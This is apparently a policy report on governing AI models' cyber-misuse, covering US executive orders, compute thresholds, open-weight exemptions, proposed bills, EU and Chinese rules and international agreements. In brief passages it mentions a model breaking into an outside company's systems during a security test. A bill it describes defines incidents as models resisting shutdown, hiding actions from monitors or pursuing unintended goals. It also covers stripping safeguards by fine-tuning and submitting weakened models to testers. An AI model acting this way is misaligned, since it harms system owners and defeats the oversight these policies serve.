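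Still, the order gave foreign governments a reason to avoid depending on American services, because Washington had cut off allies as well as adversaries, without notice, over a flaw that the developer considered minor. The November rule may add to their concern. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned companies. BIS has also warned that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them.

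If those governments and their companies switch to open-weight models, controlling hosted access becomes less useful. An American provider can't detect misuse by a customer who has left, and a future order to suspend a model would affect fewer of the people it was meant for.

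## Can governments control which models are trained and released?

Governments can regulate the developers and hosting companies in their own territory, but they can't stop a foreign developer from publishing weights. In early December 2026 the United States was reviewing its strongest closed models before release, under terms it had not published. It reportedly exempted open-weight models.

### Where a rule could apply

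A government could intervene at five points between the sale of the chips and the use of the finished model.

| Point | What a rule could require | How officials would notice a breach | Who could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chip sellers and data centres report very large customers or get permission to serve them | Sales records, electricity use, inspections | Buyers who use front companies or foreign data centres |
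| Training | Developers register large training runs, protect the weights, or leave out certain data and exercises | Data centre records, audits, whistleblowers | Foreign developers, and anyone who fine-tunes a published model |
| Testing | Developers let officials or approved testers examine a model before release | A model comes out without a test | Developers who submit a weaker version or keep a model private |
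| Release | Developers get approval before they sell access or publish weights | Public releases are obvious, but leaks and private transfers are not | Foreign developers and anonymous uploaders |
| Hosting | Cloud companies and download sites remove banned models and check their customers | Test purchases, audits, reports from victims | People who run models on their own, foreign or stolen machines |

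Governments can most easily police the early stages because few organisations buy tens of thousands of chips. An inspector at a data centre can see how much computing a customer uses, but not whether the model is learning to hack. Officials can test what a model does when it is released, but if the weights are open, any breach of the rules they find then is already permanent. Rules on hosting cover models from any country, since an American cloud company that offers a Chinese model still has to obey American law.

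Most criminals never train or release a model, so the first four kinds of rule affect them only through the developers they depend on. A state that trains its own models for espionage can exempt itself from them.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold applies a rule to models trained with more than a set number of calculations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ calculations, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. Such thresholds are convenient because developers know roughly how large a training run will be before it starts, and because training runs at universities and small companies fall far below them.

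However, the number of calculations used in training is only a proxy for capability, and a worse one as training gets more efficient. Training GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations. If the computing power needed for the same performance halves every *h* months, then after *h* × log₂(9.4 × 10²⁶ / *T*) months a new developer could match the model while staying under a threshold of *T* calculations. The table uses the estimate of 8.4 months per halving and the ends of its confidence interval.

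| Halving time | Time until an equal model falls below 10²⁶ | Time until it falls below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 1.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 8.4 months | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 14.3 months | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |

The central estimate is that by around the end of 2028, a developer could build a model as good as GPT-6 Astra without reaching California's threshold. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more and more harmless models.

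A threshold can also miss hacking skill that a developer adds through practice, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, or copies from another model by distillation.

Some proposals set the threshold in money. A bill before the US House, discussed below, would cover systems whose computing power costs more than $100 million at current cloud prices. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ calculations. If the price of computing halves, the same sum buys twice as many, so larger models fall outside the rule even if nobody finds a more efficient way to train them.

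The alternative is to test what a model can do, whatever its size, and the US government chose this approach in 2026.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It directs national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking skill. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models".

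The order also required the agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer could ask whether an unfinished model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive access. Officials and the developer would choose those partners together to help protect critical infrastructure. This part of the order explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence for developing or publishing models.

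An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Just Security, Trump withdrew that draft hours before a signing ceremony in May because of concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. The final version cut the period to 30 days and added the clause ruling out a licence.

A test of hacking skill can catch a small but unusually dangerous model that a compute threshold would miss. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train for it, but also prevents outsiders from judging whether the NSA has set a sensible standard. The agencies will also have to keep replacing the test as models improve, just as AISI has kept replacing its ranges.

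The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies gaps in the order. Developers could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. Agencies would also collect sensitive details about models and vulnerabilities in federal systems, which would attract hackers. The order provides no new money to carry it out.

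NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) views the order more favourably. It argues that any workable licensing system would need a government test for when a model has become dangerous, and that the order creates such a test while rejecting licences.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies apparently met their deadline. Bot Mutiny reports that the government has disclosed a seven-page voluntary framework, dated 31 July 2026, among the records it identified in a lawsuit brought by the Protect Democracy Project, which wants them made public. The government found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld all of them.

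The public therefore knows the framework mostly from the order that called for it and from anonymous accounts. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain's AISI, which tests American models before release. *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026) mentions a later non-public agreement on testing with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, which may be the same framework or a successor to it.

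#### Is it a licence in practice?

Critics think so because of two events in June. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. Then, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying it had planned an open launch but changed it at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

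Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, since officials now influence the standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when it is released to the public. The Center is a liberal think tank that regularly opposes the administration. But the Foundation for American Innovation, which is more sympathetic to the technology industry, also calls the order an involuntary approval system in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

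Reddy writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government used the voluntary system to shape the release of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But both events came before the framework was finished. Commerce relied on export law against Anthropic, and OpenAI agreed to a request. The events did show how the government might treat a company that refused, and every developer invited to volunteer since then has known this. No refusal is publicly known, perhaps because companies feel they have no choice or because they find the reviews useful.

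Just Security argues that the president could not have created a formal licensing system without an existing statute or a new law from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. An informal system is harder to challenge because there may be no order for a court to cancel. Developers then face some of the burdens of licensing without a published standard, a deadline for the decision or a right of appeal. Conner also worries that officials could show favouritism, for example by giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to define the power and let courts review its use.

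The gain in security is hard to judge from outside. Only 12 days passed between GPT-5.6's limited release and its clearance, while defenders need months to fix flaws. However, officials may have found problems they haven't disclosed.

Trump still describes his policy as hands-off. In September he promised to "only encourage AI" and to leave abuses to the Justice Department. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was to make developers liable for what they build. Former president Barack Obama objected that nobody regulates airlines or drug companies that way. Lawsuits are especially ill-suited to hacking, because a victim would have to find out which model the attacker used, which investigators often can't determine.

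### The exemption for open-weight models

Three people familiar with the White House's AI vetting framework said that it does not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The administration has not confirmed this.

The practical argument for the exemption is that a review would achieve little. An open-weight model might pass with its safeguards in place, but attackers could remove them after publication. In addition, the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which have no reason to send them to the NSA. Reviewing only American models could delay them while GLM-5.3 remained available to everyone.

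Supporters of open models also point to their benefits. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry statement from July, concedes that published weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the statement has 32 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, and that they warn that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. Nvidia has an interest in open-weight models because it sells the chips that people use to run them.

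Mark MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the industry's campaign went too far. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, he agrees that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt them from tests. His example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got into an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense for this to exempt the newer model from review.

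MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail the tests. He answers the objection that people would download them anyway by arguing that most users get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run models on large cloud services, both of which American law can reach. A ban would drive a dangerous model underground, where ordinary companies would avoid it, but hackers already buy stolen passwords and malware there. The ban would therefore inconvenience beginners more than organised criminals. MacCarthy concedes that offshore companies are the real enforcement problem, and suggests making access to the American market conditional on passing the tests.

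He also argues that people can strip the safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. This argument is weaker because the provider of a closed model can notice the attempt and withdraw the model.

The reported framework covers models that developers can correct after release but leaves out open-weight models, which they can't. The permanence of publishing weights seems a better reason to include these models than to leave them out, because a review is the last chance to act.

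For now, the exemption probably weakens security only a little, because the best American open-weight models are well behind the best closed ones and a voluntary American review would not have stopped the Chinese releases. The effect would be larger if an American company released an open-weight model nearly as capable as the best closed ones. Dahlkamp and colleagues wrote on 5 August that open models did not yet match the top American systems, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 later that month.

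Officials can also test open-weight models without the power to block them, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. In 2024 the NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, advised the government in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* to build up its ability to monitor the risks and not to restrict publication immediately. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, likewise rejects both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. It wants better evidence about the models and direct action to weaken the companies that make them.

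### Proposals in Congress

The two House committees behind *Beijing's AI Playbook* made 12 recommendations on 20 November 2026. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

- start an American programme to build open-weight models
- set a standard for recording where a model came from
- create an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of the models inside a product
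- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- test Chinese models systematically

Bot Mutiny adds that the ban would cover federal systems as well, with a narrow process for waivers.

The committees mainly fear dependence on Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee compares these models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later spent $5 billion to replace it. Chinese models made up 41% of model downloads from the leading site over the previous year. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months.

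These measures would do more to protect American organisations from flaws in their own software than to stop attackers from using Chinese models. A ban on federal contractors using GLM-5.3 does not affect a criminal who has downloaded it. The recommendations on testing and sharing threat information are more relevant to misuse, because they could give defenders earlier warning. A record of each model's origin would also help download sites trace modified copies of dangerous models.

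The committees also do not propose a general ban on private companies using Chinese models. According to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, Dean Ball of OpenAI has suggested a milder measure, official guidance that would make using them a regulatory risk. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

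#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced on 23 July, would let the government order a company to restrict or shut down a model. It would apply to companies that offer a system above the $100 million threshold as a hosted service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to be able to suspend individual accounts, cut off all users and shut the system down.

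The homeland security secretary could issue an order after a "covered incident". A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but it would have to obey in the meantime. This procedure is clearer than the one Anthropic had in June.

Most of the bill concerns accidents. Covered incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing goals its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended conduct also counts if it kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. A developer doesn't intend its customers' crimes, so a cyberattack that did that much damage might qualify, but an ordinary break-in would not. The power to suspend accounts would be more useful against criminals, though the big providers already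 have it.

The bill does little about published weights. It wouldn't cover a developer that publishes a model but sells no hosted service, or a host with too little revenue. The homeland security department would have to consider how developers make weights available when it updates the bill's definitions each year, so it could try to widen those definitions. Even then, a shutdown order couldn't stop people from running private copies.

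A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, was before Congress. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill after the break-in at Hugging Face. This proposal is again mainly a response to accidents.

#### The software industry's appeal

On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that many industries benefit from them, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026). Companies that build software on cheap models have a direct interest in keeping access to them.

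In a July letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, BSA (2026) supported narrow safeguards for frontier models that threaten national security, and a single national standard to replace differing state laws. The appeal therefore conflicts with a ban on open models, but not necessarily with a review of the few most capable ones.

### Europe and three American states

The EU has the strongest formal powers over both hacking risks and published weights. Under the AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law's voluntary code of practice lists offensive hacking among the risks to assess. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict them or withdraw them from the European market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

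The EU AI Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation requirements, unless their model poses systemic risk. The developer of a model like Kimi K3 therefore has, in principle, the same safety duties as the developer of a closed model. Enforcing those duties is difficult because, although the Commission can put pressure on a company with European customers, a Chinese developer with no business in Europe might ignore a fine.

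California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These risks include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. None of the attacks with published figures for harm in 2026 came near these thresholds, and in most of them a person was directing the agent. The law treats publishing weights as releasing a model, so it also applies to large open-weight developers, but it does not require them to get permission before publishing.

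New York and Illinois have passed broadly similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could find that a company had not followed its own published plan for limiting misuse. These laws focus on large companies, so a small developer that improves a published model's hacking skill would probably escape them.

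### China

China's decisions matter most for open-weight models because its companies publish the strongest ones. Its main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, regulate services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of many such services must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, who focus on the models' output, especially political content. The rules exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public, and they do not require a separate licence to publish a model's weights online.

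The government has also issued safety guidance that warns of criminals misusing open models. The guidance is voluntary, so developers largely decide for themselves whether to test a model for hacking skill or delay the release of its weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

China's official policy has favoured publishing models. The House committees quote an instruction from the State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If such a restriction covered weights, it would probably do more than any American rule to slow the supply of new open-weight models to attackers outside China.

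## Could states agree to limit the spread?

The few countries that host the leading developers could conceivably make a narrow agreement to test models for hacking skill before anyone publishes the weights. It would depend mainly on the United States and China. No such agreement exists, and none of the international initiatives of late 2026 has included a limit on publishing weights.

### What an agreement could limit

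States could try to limit attacks that use agents, the supply of agent frameworks, the training of new models or the publication of weights. Rules against attacks already exist, and states break them when they think nobody can prove it. Frameworks are too small and easy to copy for a treaty to contain. A limit on training would address the source of the problem, but the same training produces models used in medicine and ordinary programming.

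An agreement to limit the publication of model weights is the most promising option, because only a handful of developers publish models that are among the best at hacking. A breach would be obvious but irreversible, so the parties would need to test each model before release. A developer can let foreign testers use a hosted version without handing over the weights, and British and American testers assessed Kimi K3 before its weights were due to be published. If a developer submitted a deliberately weakened model, the testers could find out by repeating the tests on the published one.

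A government could cheat by letting a model's weights leak and blaming thieves. It could also secretly train a model for its own spies. Inspectors could find that model only by searching military networks, which no intelligence agency would agree to. A verifiable agreement would therefore probably leave states' own hacking tools alone and limit only what reaches everyone else.

### Why states that hack might sign

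That limitation might also make an agreement attractive. A state with its own models loses little if criminals can't download an equivalent, and its own banks and hospitals become safer. A government has less reason to agree if it benefits from criminals, either by hiring them or because they mostly attack its rivals. A country that competes by giving models away would also lose commercial influence.

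Governments that spy on each other have agreed on limits before. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, or knowingly support such theft. The agreement did not cover spying for national security. The security firm FireEye saw far fewer intrusions by Chinese groups afterwards, although the decline had begun about a year before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The United States had threatened sanctions shortly before the two leaders met, so pressure probably mattered as much as shared interest.

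### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised to pursue disarmament, while the other members gave up the right to build any. In return, those members kept the right to civilian nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their facilities. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s.

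#### Scarce material

A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are rare and hard to make. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI. Their supply is concentrated, and according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run leading models. The comparison works fairly well for training a model but poorly for using one, because each additional bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, whereas a model can be copied without more chips, and a few dozen rented chips can run even a very large one.

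#### Visible facilities

Limits on AI models would be harder to verify than limits on uranium enrichment, even though large data centres are about as hard to hide as enrichment plants. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium, measure how enriched it is, and leave seals and cameras behind. Inspectors in a data centre have no comparable way to measure a model's hacking skill. They would need to see code and training data, which companies and armies guard closely. Someone could also copy a finished model onto a disk and carry it out of the building.

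#### Copying

Copying is where the comparison fails most clearly. Stealing one warhead gives the thief one warhead, but a stolen or published model can spread without limit. Commey lists several routes to a substitute for a withheld model, including independent development, theft, leaks, distillation, resold access and a foreign release. If the routes are independent and each has a constant chance of succeeding per month, their rates add up:

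λ = λ<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub> + … + λ<sub>n</sub>

The average wait for the first success is 1/λ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has four routes and each would take two years on average. The first success would then take six months on average. An agreement that closed one route completely would add only two months, while one that closed three would extend the wait to two years. Real routes differ in speed, so closing the fastest, which for most criminals is a published model, would help more than closing one of four equal routes.

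#### Civilian use

Inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, and most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 3–5%, while weapons typically use about 90%. AI models have no comparable physical measure, because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Test scores are the closest substitute, but they depend heavily on how testers set up the test.

The treaty's promise of civilian benefits does have a useful parallel, because countries without leading developers would want something in return for accepting limits on the models they can download. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the strongest models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the American order of June 2026 showed this access can disappear within days. They propose negotiated guarantees of access for these countries, along with shared regional computing and open-weight models as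 a fallback. A ban on publishing the weights of strong models would remove much of that fallback, so the guarantees would have to be credible.

### The proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the best-known case for treating AI like nuclear technology in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They wanted to stop terrorists and other "rogue actors" from getting AI that could help them make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Their plan for this has three parts:

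- Governments track advanced chips as they track fissile material, with licences, inspections and features in the chips that report their location or stop them working in the wrong place.
- Developers protect the weights of dangerous models from theft, and do not publish them.
- Companies build safeguards into hosted models and check the identity of customers who need dangerous skills for legitimate work.

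"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that rival powers will cooperate to limit the spread of AI that could be used as a weapon, because none of them wants terrorists to have it. For competition between the powers, it proposes deterrence, in which each side could sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI, for instance by hacking its data centres. The strategy therefore assumes that the great powers keep strong hacking abilities while everyone else is denied them.

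AI policy researcher Helen Toner objected to this approach in an April 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argued that as training gets cheaper, a government that wants to keep an AI skill scarce eventually has to monitor ordinary people's computers. She would instead strengthen defences during what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between when a model first has a dangerous skill and when that skill is widely available.

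In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that non-proliferation is brittle because it concentrates powerful models in a few companies and one leak can undo it. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that still work when attackers have the same tools.

These objections apply more strongly to hacking than to biological weapons, because hacking skill is closer to ordinary programming and defenders can fix software. Events in 2026 support Toner's forecast, since within months open-weight models matched Claude Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits. They are less encouraging about her remedy, because most of the reported open-source flaws were still unfixed when Project Glasswing's head start ended. Controls that lengthen the buffer would give defenders more time to fix such flaws, and Toner's argument is against relying on those controls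 indefinitely.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, doubted that deterrence by sabotage would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. The threat of sabotage is also less relevant to criminals, because they have no data centre to attack.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The closest precedent for controlling hacking tools is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that has coordinated export controls on conventional arms and dual-use technology since 1996. The United States, Russia and most of Europe belong to it, but China and Israel do not. Members decide by consensus which items to control, and each then writes its own law.

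In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls related to "intrusion software", which they defined roughly as software designed to evade a computer's defences and then take data or change how programs run. Companies had been selling such products to governments that used them against journalists and dissidents. The controls covered the systems that create, deliver or command intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

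The wording covered much more than spyware. Researchers who find a flaw often send a working exploit to colleagues or the software's maker abroad, and this could count as exporting controlled technology. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most critical. Google expected to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of legal uncertainty about the controls.

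The American government abandoned its draft and asked the other members to change the text. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents. The revised American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

The controls gave governments some power over known sellers. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan spyware company, and made the company apply for individual licences. But the controls did not end the trade, partly because a government can approve any sale it likes. Israel, which licenses its own companies' exports, allowed NSO Group to sell the Pegasus spyware to many countries.

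For AI agents, the main gap in the Wassenaar controls is the exemption for software "in the public domain", meaning software anyone may obtain and pass on. Free frameworks are exempt, and published model weights very likely would be too. The controls might cover a commercial product such as the paid edition of ARTEX, but it probably comes from China, which isn't a member. Russia's membership is now an obstacle too, because any member can block changes to the control list.

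The most useful lesson comes from the negotiators' wording. They described a technique that attackers and defenders both use, and writing exceptions for defenders then took years. A treaty on "hacking agents" would repeat that mistake, but one limited to published models above a measured level of skill would affect far fewer people.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to deal with the commercial market in hacking tools and services. About 25 states signed the first declaration, along with companies and civil society groups, but Israel did not. In April 2025 more than 20 states backed a voluntary code of practice on regulating sellers, using hacking tools lawfully, overseeing that use and not buying from irresponsible companies.

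It improves on Wassenaar by covering governments as customers. Spyware companies depend on government contracts, so a group of governments that refused to buy from the worst sellers could change the market without defining what counts as an exploit. A government could apply the same principle to contractors that sell hacking agents.

The process has produced shared standards, but the code has no inspections or penalties, and there is little public evidence that it has reduced abuse. The code also has limited relevance to criminals who use free tools, because they have no government contracts to lose.

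### States that shelter or hire attackers

UN members already have voluntary norms for this. In 2015 a group of government experts agreed on 11, which the General Assembly then endorsed. Under two of these, states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts with computers, and should seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and techniques. Under a further report in 2021, a state that learns of such an attack from its territory should take reasonable steps to stop it. The state doesn't have to monitor everything on its networks, and it isn't responsible for an attack just because the attack came from its territory.

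States disagree about whether they have a binding legal duty to stop attackers. In 1949, in the Corfu Channel case about mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to harm others. France, Germany and Japan apply that duty to computer networks, while the United States has doubted that its application to them is settled law. Agents make the duty harder to meet because they work so fast that a warning sent between governments would often arrive too late. Arresting the operators and closing down the sellers would matter more than such warnings.

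A state that hires attackers has clearer obligations. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for the acts of its own agencies and of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The test for control is strict. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but held that this did not make it responsible for the rebels' own abuses. Responsibility would have required effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. The court did hold that the United States had itself broken international law by arming and training the rebels.

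By analogy, a government that gives a gang an agent framework is probably not responsible for every later break-in, though supplying it might itself be unlawful. If officials also choose the targets and direct the operation, the government is responsible for the attacks.

Using an AI agent doesn't change who is responsible for an attack, because a model is a tool and can't be held legally responsible. A state is responsible for its agencies even when officials exceed their orders, so it would be hard to argue that it isn't responsible when an agency's software goes beyond its instructions. Responsibility is harder to establish when a contractor's agent attacks a target the government never named. But an agent's logs could give investigators better evidence of government control than they usually get from human hackers.

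UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that AI must not become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He was talking about the use of force, but the same reasoning applies to hacking.

These rules cover only unlawful conduct, and international law does not clearly forbid spying. Even if investigators proved that a government had directed GTG-1002's campaign, lawyers would disagree about whether the government had broken international law.

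### What was on the table at the end of 2026

Governments made four overlapping proposals between September and November.

| Initiative | Cyber misuse | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Mentions AI systems breaking into real computers, but not criminals' use of them | Not mentioned |
| Paris Call, 9 November | A priority for testing, with alerts about serious incidents | Developers acknowledge the risk of people removing safeguards |
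| UN call for a framework, 23 November | Guterres cited recent cyberattacks as a reason to act | Not among the listed elements |
| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November | Only a general aim of keeping AI from "bad actors" | Not mentioned |

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), issued in September, has the most ambitious idea for enforcement. In it, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models reach agreed levels of capability. The listed supporters include Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States or China.

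The Paris Call is the most relevant to misuse. Its signatories promised a common framework for testing models, with a particular focus on dangers including hacking, and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings. The part on open weights is cautious. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers "acknowledge" that people can remove safeguards and that this needs to be addressed while preserving the benefits of open-weight models. They also promise ways to shut down models "within their control", which excludes downloaded copies.

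*Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies as first-day signatories. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined by the next day, and by 23 November President Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta were missing at the launch, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Neither the first-day list nor the next day's includes a Chinese developer. Hugging Face signed, and because it runs the leading download site, its signature could matter more for published weights than those of several of the governments.

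CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement. Macron has suggested one remedy, making access to markets conditional on agreement to the declaration's principles (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026)). Like an EU fine, this would matter little to a developer with no foreign business to lose.

At a summit in Barbados, Guterres called on member states to develop a framework within a year, with independent oversight and openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a leading AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and wanted the power to cut off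 a model as a condition of buying it. Both ideas require an identifiable supplier, and a downloaded model may not have one.

Britain plans to negotiate its Manchester Compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The compact's four aims are human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. AISI is due to publish details of possible standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also mentions a recent attack on Britain's welfare department that officials suspected AI tools had enabled, so misuse may get more attention in the negotiations than the four aims suggest.

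The G20 has one clear advantage over the Paris Call, because the United States and China are both members. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both. But the G20 decides by consensus and also includes Russia, so any of these three countries could block a limit on published weights.
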